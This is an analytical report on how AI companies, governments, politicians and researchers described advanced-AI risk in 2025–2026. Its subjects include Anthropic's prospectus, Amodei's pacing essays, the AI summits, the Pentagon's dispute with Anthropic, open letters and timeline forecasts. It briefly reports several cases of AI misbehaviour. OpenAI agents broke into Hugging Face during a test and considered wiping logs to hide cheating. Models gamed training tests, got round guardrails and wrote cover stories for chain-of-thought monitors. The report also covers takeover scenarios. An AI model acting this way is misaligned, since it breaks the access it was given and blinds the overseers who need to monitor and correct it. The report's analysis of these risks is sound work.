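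These are close to safety researchers' arguments about speed, recursive self-improvement and supervision, but Anthropic has put them into a document for which its directors are legally responsible. The prospectus still adds little evidence that control is falling behind, because Anthropic says that these things could happen without saying how likely they are.

The page count is even weaker evidence. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Many of Anthropic's 93 pages cover other risks. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes passages about natural disasters and tensions with China that could interrupt chip supplies from Taiwan, cloud companies that both supply Anthropic and compete with it, and electricity and water for data centres.

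Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering matter. In his view, Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

The wording supports him. According to one passage that the Los Angeles Times quotes, advanced AI could pose existential risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly". An investor who read only that sentence would conclude that the danger comes from careless firms. Many safety researchers worry that a careful company could also lose control, because nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in September that the company did "not yet have a plan" for doing so.

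Mowshowitz's request is unusual, however. No prospectus has ever given its managers' odds of human extinction, and the lawyers would probably have struck them out. So the cautious wording may reflect the kind of document it is more than what Anthropic's leaders believe. The wording still matters because many investors will know the company's views only from the prospectus.

His second complaint is about the business plan. As he reads the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it intends to automate its research until AI builds AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails. He also takes it to mean that the company won't slow down alone and that the whole industry would have to slow down together. If he is right, Anthropic describes recursive self-improvement as both a danger and the way to stay in business, in different parts of the prospectus.

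Anthropic may sincerely believe that slower progress would be safer, but its contracts also make slower progress very expensive. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI arm about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it was available, which the company expected in December. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. At that level, payments to this one supplier would take more than half of Anthropic's revenue. Its customers mostly pay by use, while many of its costs are fixed, so any slowdown that reduced sales would quickly hurt its finances.

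Investors who dislike how Anthropic handles this conflict can do little except sell. According to the Los Angeles Times, the share structure gives public shareholders no voice in running the company. The founders keep control through a special class of shares, which protects the mission from investors who only want profit but also protects the founders from investors who think they are taking too much risk.

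### What the heads of the companies say

A chief executive's essays on his own website are a better guide to how he wants people to see the problem than a prospectus, which lawyers review. Dario Amodei has written enough of these essays to compare them over time.

Amodei's requests have become much stronger. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it was less clear what form these risks would take or how to test for them. The company therefore mostly asked for transparency, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. By June 2026 he wanted compulsory testing by outsiders and a government agency that could block a dangerous model, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft.

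On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow the growth of capability until safety research could catch up. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (roughly, "Amodei asks for laws to slow frontier AI") lists the three steps he proposed. Companies would accept embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with almost the same access as employees. Democratic governments and the industry would together regulate the pace of progress. The United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. That month he also warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the whole internet.

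In the second part of the essay, on 30 November, he turned this into five principles for a law. As Diario TI and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic delays pretraining of its next AI model by six weeks or more; CEO proposes five principles for regulation") describe them, they are:

- *Risk assessment.* Developers would have to assess a new frontier model when they begin to train it and when they begin to use it internally, as well as before release. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
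- *Testing and audits.* Government agencies, or private bodies that the government has licensed, would test the models. Regulators could stop a release, and could also stop training or use inside the company.
- *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company would have to admit them, as banks admit their supervisors.
- *A speed limit on self-improvement.* After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
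- *Safety in step with capability.* A regulator could block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei left the choice of levels to a qualified agency.

Most of this applies before customers see a product, which is a real change from inspecting AI at release. It responds to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, in which the harm occurred during a test. The speed limit also addresses the worry that new generations of AI would follow one another too quickly for proper review. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

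Anthropic is voluntarily trying out a 14-day wait. The law Amodei wants would make every company wait at least four times as long. This is inconsistent only if a company should do alone whatever it asks of all companies. The first company to slow down in a race loses ground, and Amodei thinks the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But the difference between the two waits makes his warnings a poor guide to what Anthropic will do if no law passes.

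He still promises great benefits, even as Anthropic's warnings have grown. In the same essay he wrote that Anthropic remained committed to a future of abundance and medical and scientific wonders.

OpenAI's leaders have moved in a similar direction. In a blog post in early September, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued that developers would need more powerful AI to make later AI safe. But he also called a race towards recursive self-improvement risky and favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules, according to Fortune (2026). On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman went further and proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The proposal is surprising from two people who sell AI, but for now it would not take any product off the market, because it would limit machines that nobody has built yet.

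Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, when the company introduced one that it said ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Anthropic wants a legal limit on the speed of such self-improvement. The divide between promotion and warning therefore now also exists between companies, and it depends partly on whether executives describe automated research as an achievement or a hazard. Anthropic also released new frontier models that November.

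### Are the warnings advertising?

Many people think the heads of AI companies warn about AI because doing so benefits their companies. This claim has two versions, which lead to different predictions. In the first, warnings work as advertising, because people infer that a product that might end the world is very powerful and that a company worried about this is trustworthy. The State of AI argued that talk of existential risk had for years been an easy way for Anthropic to stand out, and Quartz interpreted Amodei's January essay as partly an attempt to position the company. In the second, companies warn in order to get regulations that keep rivals out.

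Only two of the 13 large listed developers acknowledged misalignment anywhere in the documents that Saeri and colleagues collected, and none acknowledged that the race itself was dangerous. This is some evidence that frightening talk is not good advertising in general, since one would otherwise expect most AI companies to use it. The test is rough because these were formal documents and not advertisements, but the companies seemed reluctant to tell investors how dangerous their products might become.

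Warnings could still be good advertising for a company that has made caution its brand. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes a passage in which Amodei comes close to saying so. Amodei recalls that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice, and he says customers sometimes have a similar effect. He presents this as a way to improve the whole industry, and it may be, but it also shows that a reputation for safety helps Anthropic hire people who are in short supply. Anthropic's warnings may be sincere even though it benefits commercially from that reputation.

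Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a column on a conservative American website, makes the argument about rivals most bluntly. The columnist accepts that Amodei wants regulation, but says the auditing bodies would be run by people funded by Anthropic, its investors or its founders' friends and relatives. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, makes a milder case. He thinks that rules written for companies with many lawyers would let those companies write the rules and keep newcomers out. He adds that Amodei writes at length about how to align AI but says nothing about how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it.

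The rules Anthropic proposed in June would be poorly suited to crushing small competitors, because they would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. In November Amodei again asked for a law that left smaller companies alone. Most startups could ignore such a law. It would burden Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others of that size, which can all afford lawyers.

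A weaker version of Le Pogam's argument still holds. A startup would become subject to the rules just as it grew large enough to threaten the leaders. A compulsory wait for everyone would also tend to keep companies in their current order, which benefits whoever is ahead. But if Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's plan depends on automating its own research, limiting the speed of that research would hurt Anthropic too.

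Amodei does want to hold back one group of rivals, those in authoritarian states, and says so openly. He would combine the rules at home with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centres, because he thinks authoritarian states must not reach the most powerful AI first.

Part of Hot Air's charge about the auditors can be checked. Staff move between AI companies and outside testers, which is a good reason for strict rules about who may be an auditor. But it doesn't show that Anthropic would control the auditors, especially since Amodei's proposal has government agencies run the tests or license the testers.

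Other critics accuse Anthropic of nearly the opposite. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, relays accusations that the company opposed independent agencies, mandatory safety plans and whistleblower protections while letting people think it supported strong oversight. Both sets of critics could be right if Anthropic wanted only the rules that suited it. To judge that, readers would need to know which rules it has fought for against its own interests, and they can't learn that from its essays.

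A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its priorities than its chief executive's writing. Amodei says Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, replies that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes had no real choice. Most recently, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move over 100 more. These people could have been making products, so moving them was a real sacrifice. But some of their work also benefits the company. Better security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, protects what is probably Anthropic's most valuable property from theft. Anthropic also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000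 internal security problems, which would benefit any company. And Amodei called the voluntary measures experiments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking its word.

Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei announced the delay, by 5% according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (roughly, "fear of losing control"), which cites CNBC. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and had already been volatile. Amodei also wrote in the essay that Anthropic was replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which Claude had helped it to write faster, and Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Investors may have bought Anthropic because they thought Claude was about to take those companies' customers. Even if they bought because of the delay, they may have expected fewer accidents, or rules that would hurt Anthropic's competitors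 more. The rise doesn't show which of these explanations is right, so it is weak evidence that safety is profitable and even weaker evidence that the delay was a stunt.

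## How governments and politicians describe advanced AI

Governments publish their views on AI in declarations, speeches and plans. Every country that signs a joint declaration has to accept every sentence, so the text may greatly understate what some of them fear. Comparing one year's declaration with the next is still useful, because diplomats argue over single words.

### From Safety to Action to Impact

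Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) begins with AI's "enormous global opportunities". It then warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, partly because of "unintended issues of control". The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed it. They promised to study the risks together and to meet again, but they did not agree to limit any model.

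France called the February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit. Its closing statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and stressed human rights, inequality and help for developing countries, with safety as one concern among several. According to ANI (2025), 58 countries signed it, as did the European Union and the African Union. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for very different reasons. The British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and said too little about national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation in his speech at the summit.

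India named the February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit and focused on spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries. More than 80 countries, this time including the United States, endorsed a non-binding declaration in favour of secure and trustworthy AI.

The change in the summits' names is weak evidence that governments stopped worrying about safety between 2023 and 2026. Each host picked a name that suited its own interests, and a text that 80 countries can accept will usually be blander than one for 29 signatories. The word "safety" also returned in November 2026, when the United Nations and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety.

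### The renamed institutes

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. Before the change, the institute had tested whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether they could act on their own, and how easily users could get round their safeguards. Under the new name, it continued this work and did more on loss of control. In April 2025 it published tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, and in July it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment and control.

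The United States went further in June 2025, when its AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The old institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release, and the new centre kept voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. One of its new tasks was to examine foreign AI, which led to a critical report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek that September. Another was to oppose foreign rules that would burden American companies, including those whose models it tests.

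### The race as an argument against regulation

In Paris, Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes his warning that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Vance also accused authoritarian regimes of using stolen AI to strengthen their armies and spy on people.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, the White House told agencies to remove rules that slowed AI, speed up the building of data centres and export American systems to allies. It also acknowledged that nobody understands the inner workings of frontier models well, and recommended research on controlling them. But it mostly left developers free to decide how to respond to that concern.

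In September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, President Trump answered that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Later that month he said the country would not be "putting on brakes", and he signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies.

The White House's position barely changed between February 2025 and September 2026, even though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during that time. OpenAI, however, changed its position. Abiri recounts that in March 2025 the company warned the government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". By November 2026 its leaders were proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. This is fairly good evidence that the positions of the administration and the leading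 laboratories have diverged.

Politicians who describe AI as a race argue that a rival will build the technology whatever America does, and that the country that builds it first will be safer. They conclude that regulation makes America less safe because it slows American developers.

Suppose a law made American developers spend two months on outside tests before they could use a new model. If the best Chinese developer were six months behind, America would still lead by four months. If it were only one month behind, China would be ahead for a month.

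Abiri, a law professor at Peking University who is also affiliated with Yale, thinks a lead in AI is worth little because capabilities spread so fast. He notes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. These figures date from early 2025 and are based on people's votes on which chatbot gave the better answer, so they are weak evidence about skills such as hacking.

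He also denies that regulation slows development much. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, and he credits environmental standards with producing the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. One research review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. He may well be right about rules that require developers to report incidents or secure their models, but he can't be right about the compulsory wait that Amodei has proposed, since its purpose is to slow developers down.

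Abiri denies that being the first to build advanced AI without safeguards makes a country safer. He argues that deregulation would soon make propaganda and cyberattacks easier, later help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually lead countries to deploy systems they could not control.

Rendall and his co-authors also warn of war. Nobody can count AI capability the way satellites can count missiles, so two countries could each believe that they would win. A government might also fear that a rival was about to use AI to find its submarines and destroy its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such an attack. Rendall and his co-authors reply that the fear alone could make a government quick to strike in a crisis.

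The strongest answer to these critics is that AI may speed up its own development. A lead of one month could then grow until nobody could catch up, and how quickly earlier models spread would be a poor guide to how quickly later ones will. Supporters of the race can also use Abiri's evidence against him. If China can match American models within months, American rules will bind only American companies and won't keep dangerous capabilities out of the world.

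The race argument works well against a long American pause that China does not join. It is much weaker against rules that cause little delay, and against rules that make models harder to steal, which protect the American lead. It also doesn't address loss of control, because a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it can't control. The argument therefore supports being selective about safety rules rather than rejecting them all.

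### Is China racing?

China's official plans fit the view of Rendall and colleagues that the country is not yet racing to superintelligence. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for AI adoption in industry and public services but none for superintelligence. A few months earlier, President Xi Jinping had told the country's top leaders that AI brought unprecedented risks. In the United States, by contrast, a commission set up by Congress recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the best people at most mental tasks).

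China emphasizes using AI, but in September 2025 the head of Alibaba, one of its largest technology companies, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. American companies began racing without waiting for an official plan, and Chinese companies could do the same. American export controls also limit China's access to the best chips, which may partly explain its emphasis on using AI.

If, as Rendall and his co-authors argue, nobody can reliably measure AI capability from outside, a secret Chinese or American effort would be difficult to rule out. The evidence supports them on China's declared policy, but it is less reassuring about what China would do if it saw a chance to win.

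### Politicians who warn

In the United States, politicians from both parties have warned about advanced AI. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, and Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, the bill would ban superintelligence, pause advanced development until federal safety rules existed, and create a cabinet-level agency for AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, said in November that Congress could not wait until 2027. The Republican senator Josh Hawley and a Democrat have sponsored a bill that would require federal testing of advanced systems.

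Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists from the leading companies would have to speak up, and Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. These politicians clearly use researchers' warnings in their speeches, but it is harder to say whether the warnings changed anyone's mind. Sanders, for example, also blamed "the greed of the Big Tech oligarchs", and he was attacking large corporations long before he discussed superintelligence.

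These politicians need an answer to the race argument too, because a pause in America alone would leave China free to continue. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, proposed immediately stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating a deal with China to make the stop international. Under this plan, America would give up part of its lead before knowing whether China will agree.

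### The European Union, China and the United Nations

The European Union presents AI mainly as a question of rights, trust and risk. The preamble to its AI Act repeats the Bletchley summit's phrase about control and alignment almost word for word. But the Union also wants to compete. In an April 2025 plan that Abiri cites, the European Commission said it aimed to become "a global leader in Artificial Intelligence".

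Chinese officials usually speak of development and security together. They also say that every country should have access to AI and that no country should monopolize it, which is partly a complaint about American chip controls. Still, unlike the United States, China signed all three of the declarations made at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi.

The United Nations has become more worried about advanced AI. When Secretary-General António Guterres launched a series of talks and a panel of 40 experts in September 2025, he spoke mostly of shared rules, science and help for poorer countries (*Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*). In his opening speech at a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, he cited AI developers' own warnings of existential risk and cautioned against a race to the bottom on safety standards, according to WAM's *UN chief urges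 global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The summit was about safety, so some change of emphasis was to be expected.

Guterres asked governments to agree on a common framework for managing AI risk within a year. According to Business Standard, it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency and independent oversight of advanced models. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that he said power was moving from states to a few companies and people, and that he denied wanting to stop innovation. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that a government buying an AI system should have the right to switch it off, and that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank.

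The call is not binding. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* (roughly, "greatest transfer of power in human history") found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, and no named donors for the $3 billion fund that Guterres wants for poorer countries. He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to seek that support.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

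In 2026 the Trump administration punished Anthropic over limits the company had placed on its AI model, Claude. The Defense Department had begun using Claude in March 2025 and that September insisted on having it for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

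In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which stops defence contractors from using its products in their work for the department. He relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

The government says the issue is reliability. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), its evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate mid-operation. Anthropic says the government was retaliating against it for speaking about AI safety, and that a law meant for hostile foreign suppliers now threatens any contractor that refuses a demand.

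The courts have split over the two designations. On 27 August a federal judge in California found that one was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government's position in contract talks, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic may have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges had to decide only whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, and they gave the government the benefit of the doubt on national security. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

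Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by late November. The ban remains in force, and the department told MeriTalk that it has stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

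The case is weaker evidence that the government punishes warnings about AI than Anthropic suggests in its petition, because the dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, not whether people might lose control of a superintelligence. It shows that the two sides disagree about who should have control. Anthropic treats its two limits as safeguards against misuse, while the Pentagon sees the company as a supplier that could overrule a military decision.

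In November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court not to rehear the Anthropic case and pointed to the company's own statements about the threats frontier models pose to the world, Foretek reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

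## What researchers say in letters, resignations and surveys

Bernie Sanders and the think tank that sided with the Pentagon against Anthropic both cited people who work on AI, but they drew very different conclusions. Most of what the public hears from AI researchers is testimony, in letters, resignations, lectures and interviews. Surveys are a different kind of evidence. Suppose 50 nurses sign a letter saying that a hospital ward is unsafe. They know the ward, so the letter may be excellent evidence about it. But it is poor evidence of what the hospital's nurses think in general, because nobody counted those who read it and refused to sign. A survey of a random sample of all the nurses would measure that, though most of them may never have worked on the ward.

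### The letters of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 call for a six-month pause, published a shorter and more drastic statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this would be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October, though the Institute's own pages give other dates. The next day TechCentral.ie's *'Godfathers' of modern AI join call for cooling off of superintelligence research* (2025) reported more than 850 signatories. The Center for AI Safety later put the number above 50,000.

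*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including the AI researchers Hinton, Bengio and Russell, five Nobel laureates, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and the actor Stephen Fry. This breadth may impress politicians, but it adds little to the technical case, since Fry, for example, has no special knowledge of whether people could control a superintelligence.

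Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said of superintelligence that "experts want to ban it", but the letter shows only that some experts do, and even those who signed understood the letter in different ways. Russell said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Someone who agreed with him could sign the same sentence as someone who wanted superintelligence never to exist.

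*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, drew 1,134 signatures on its first day from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Within days the software developer Simon Willison reported 1,324. Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed.

The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They argued that society might need more time, but that competition kept any single company or country from slowing down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, points out that this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. An employee who wanted AI to go faster for now could still sign it.

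Fortune (2026) found the letter's wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the regulatory climate might explain it. Export controls had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of a model. Sam Altman also told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter was therefore partly a company document, which may also explain its wording. Employees whose chief executive or chief scientist had signed it took little risk by adding their names, and may even have felt some pressure to do so.

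The signature totals for the letters of 2023, 2025 and 2026 don't show a trend, because different groups of people were signing different statements. But it is new that more than a thousand employees, along with several of their leaders, have asked a government to prepare to slow their own industry.

In September 2026 Hinton and Bengio also wrote a paper with Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others about an intelligence explosion, or runaway recursive self-improvement. Co-writing a paper usually requires more agreement than signing a letter, because co-authors have to accept the argument as well as the conclusion.

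### A resignation and a reply

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He had previously worked at OpenAI and said neither company was acting responsibly. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports that he accused Anthropic of racing because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory.

When NPR asked what he had seen that led him to this view, Coxon gave mostly general reasons. He said that capabilities were accelerating and that nobody yet knew how to control the systems safely or whether the problem would be solved in time. His main example was the break-in at Hugging Face. He said OpenAI's agents had worried about failing their test if people saw that they had cheated, and had considered wiping the logs of their own thoughts.

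All of this was available to people outside Anthropic. Coxon may know more than he said, but his resignation is better evidence of his sincerity than of anything new about the models. He left a well-paid job and, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, pledged in November to donate his equity, so it is hard to argue that he was warning about AI to get rich.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly supported him within minutes. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote in the post where he put the risk of extinction at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. His estimate covers ten years and concerns the risk from a kind of system that does not exist yet, not from the versions of Claude on sale that week.

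Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, though they seem to agree about the danger. They disagree about whether a worried person does more good inside the company or outside it. Resignations are therefore a poor measure of how worried a company's staff are.

### The warnings of November 2026

Several well-known researchers became much more alarmed in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 after all and that he was "scared, sad, and angry".

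His group tries to predict when a company will have a "superhuman AI researcher", which they define roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

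These forecasts have moved a lot in a short time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for automating software engineering, an easier milestone, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in August that the group's timelines had hardly changed. Three months later, Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher jumped from about 2030 to 2027. The group deserves credit for publishing its forecasts, which lets anyone see how often they change. But a forecast that can move by three years because of one report could easily move again.

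The earliest date, February 2027, comes from a computer model that the group uses to simulate many possible futures. In August, even the model's most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that this had happened. They kept only the simulated futures that matched it and took the median date among those. The date therefore rests on a small fraction of the simulations from a model whose forecast had just been badly off, and the group says it has no firm explanation of what went wrong. Simpler methods, such as extending recent trends, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

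Paul Christiano began his November lectures by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and some risk even in the next six to twelve months. By a takeover he means that AI systems would be in charge, and that anybody who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. In the same lecture, he said that there was no quantitative model or comparable past event from which to calculate the risk, so any number, including his own, was someone's subjective opinion.

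The third warning came from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. According to Mother Jones, she said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The word "naively" suggests that the calculation may be too simple. If AI went through such a feedback loop, she expected the resulting systems to be able to overpower humanity very easily. She also said the debate urgently needed far more concrete evidence, and of better quality.

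Cotra, Kokotajlo and Christiano reach similar conclusions, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached them separately. Cotra works for METR, which wrote the report, Kokotajlo's group calls it the biggest single influence on its new forecast, and Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes Christiano's predictions as a prominent reaction to it. If METR has overestimated how much AI speeds up research, all three warnings become weaker. Christiano's would probably weaken least, because he also argues from the Hugging Face break-in and from the way developers train their models.

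### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported the views of more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. The models had progressed rapidly in mathematics, science and cybersecurity, and had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests.

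The sources gave two main technical reasons. One was that more capable models are better at gaming the tests used in reinforcement learning, sometimes by getting round safety guardrails. The other concerned chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other programs read a model's written reasoning to look for bad intentions. Some advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the monitor.

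Mills's reporting is more useful than most of the testimony because it concerns systems that outsiders cannot examine, but this also means they cannot check it. She doesn't name her sources, and people without concerns have little reason to contact a reporter. Her two dozen sources could also be right that "many" colleagues share their doubts without knowing whether that means a tenth of the staff or most of them.

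The sources disagreed about the remedy, so they are less likely to have been repeating an agreed message. Some thought the problems were fixable, some wanted their companies to stop training new models, and others discussed keeping the best models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson seemed to reject that last idea, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In the replies Mills reports, neither company denied that the models were hard to control.

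### Researchers who doubt the forecasts

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in late November. They disagree mainly about whether AI could improve itself very quickly by making better use of a fixed supply of chips. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he expects much more modest advances, such as AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

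Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, though a 10% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years would once have sounded alarming. The two men agreed that society needed a plan either way. People who doubt that advanced AI will arrive soon can still be quite worried about it. LeCun's doubts are different, since he questions whether language models will reach human level at all.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, goes further than Erdil in criticizing the evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that forecasters rely too much on tidy test problems with clear right answers. He compared those tests with data on how AI performs on real work at Google and OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, even after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards. By his calculation, the usual charts overstate these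 lengths by a factor of 41 for Google and 33 for OpenAI.

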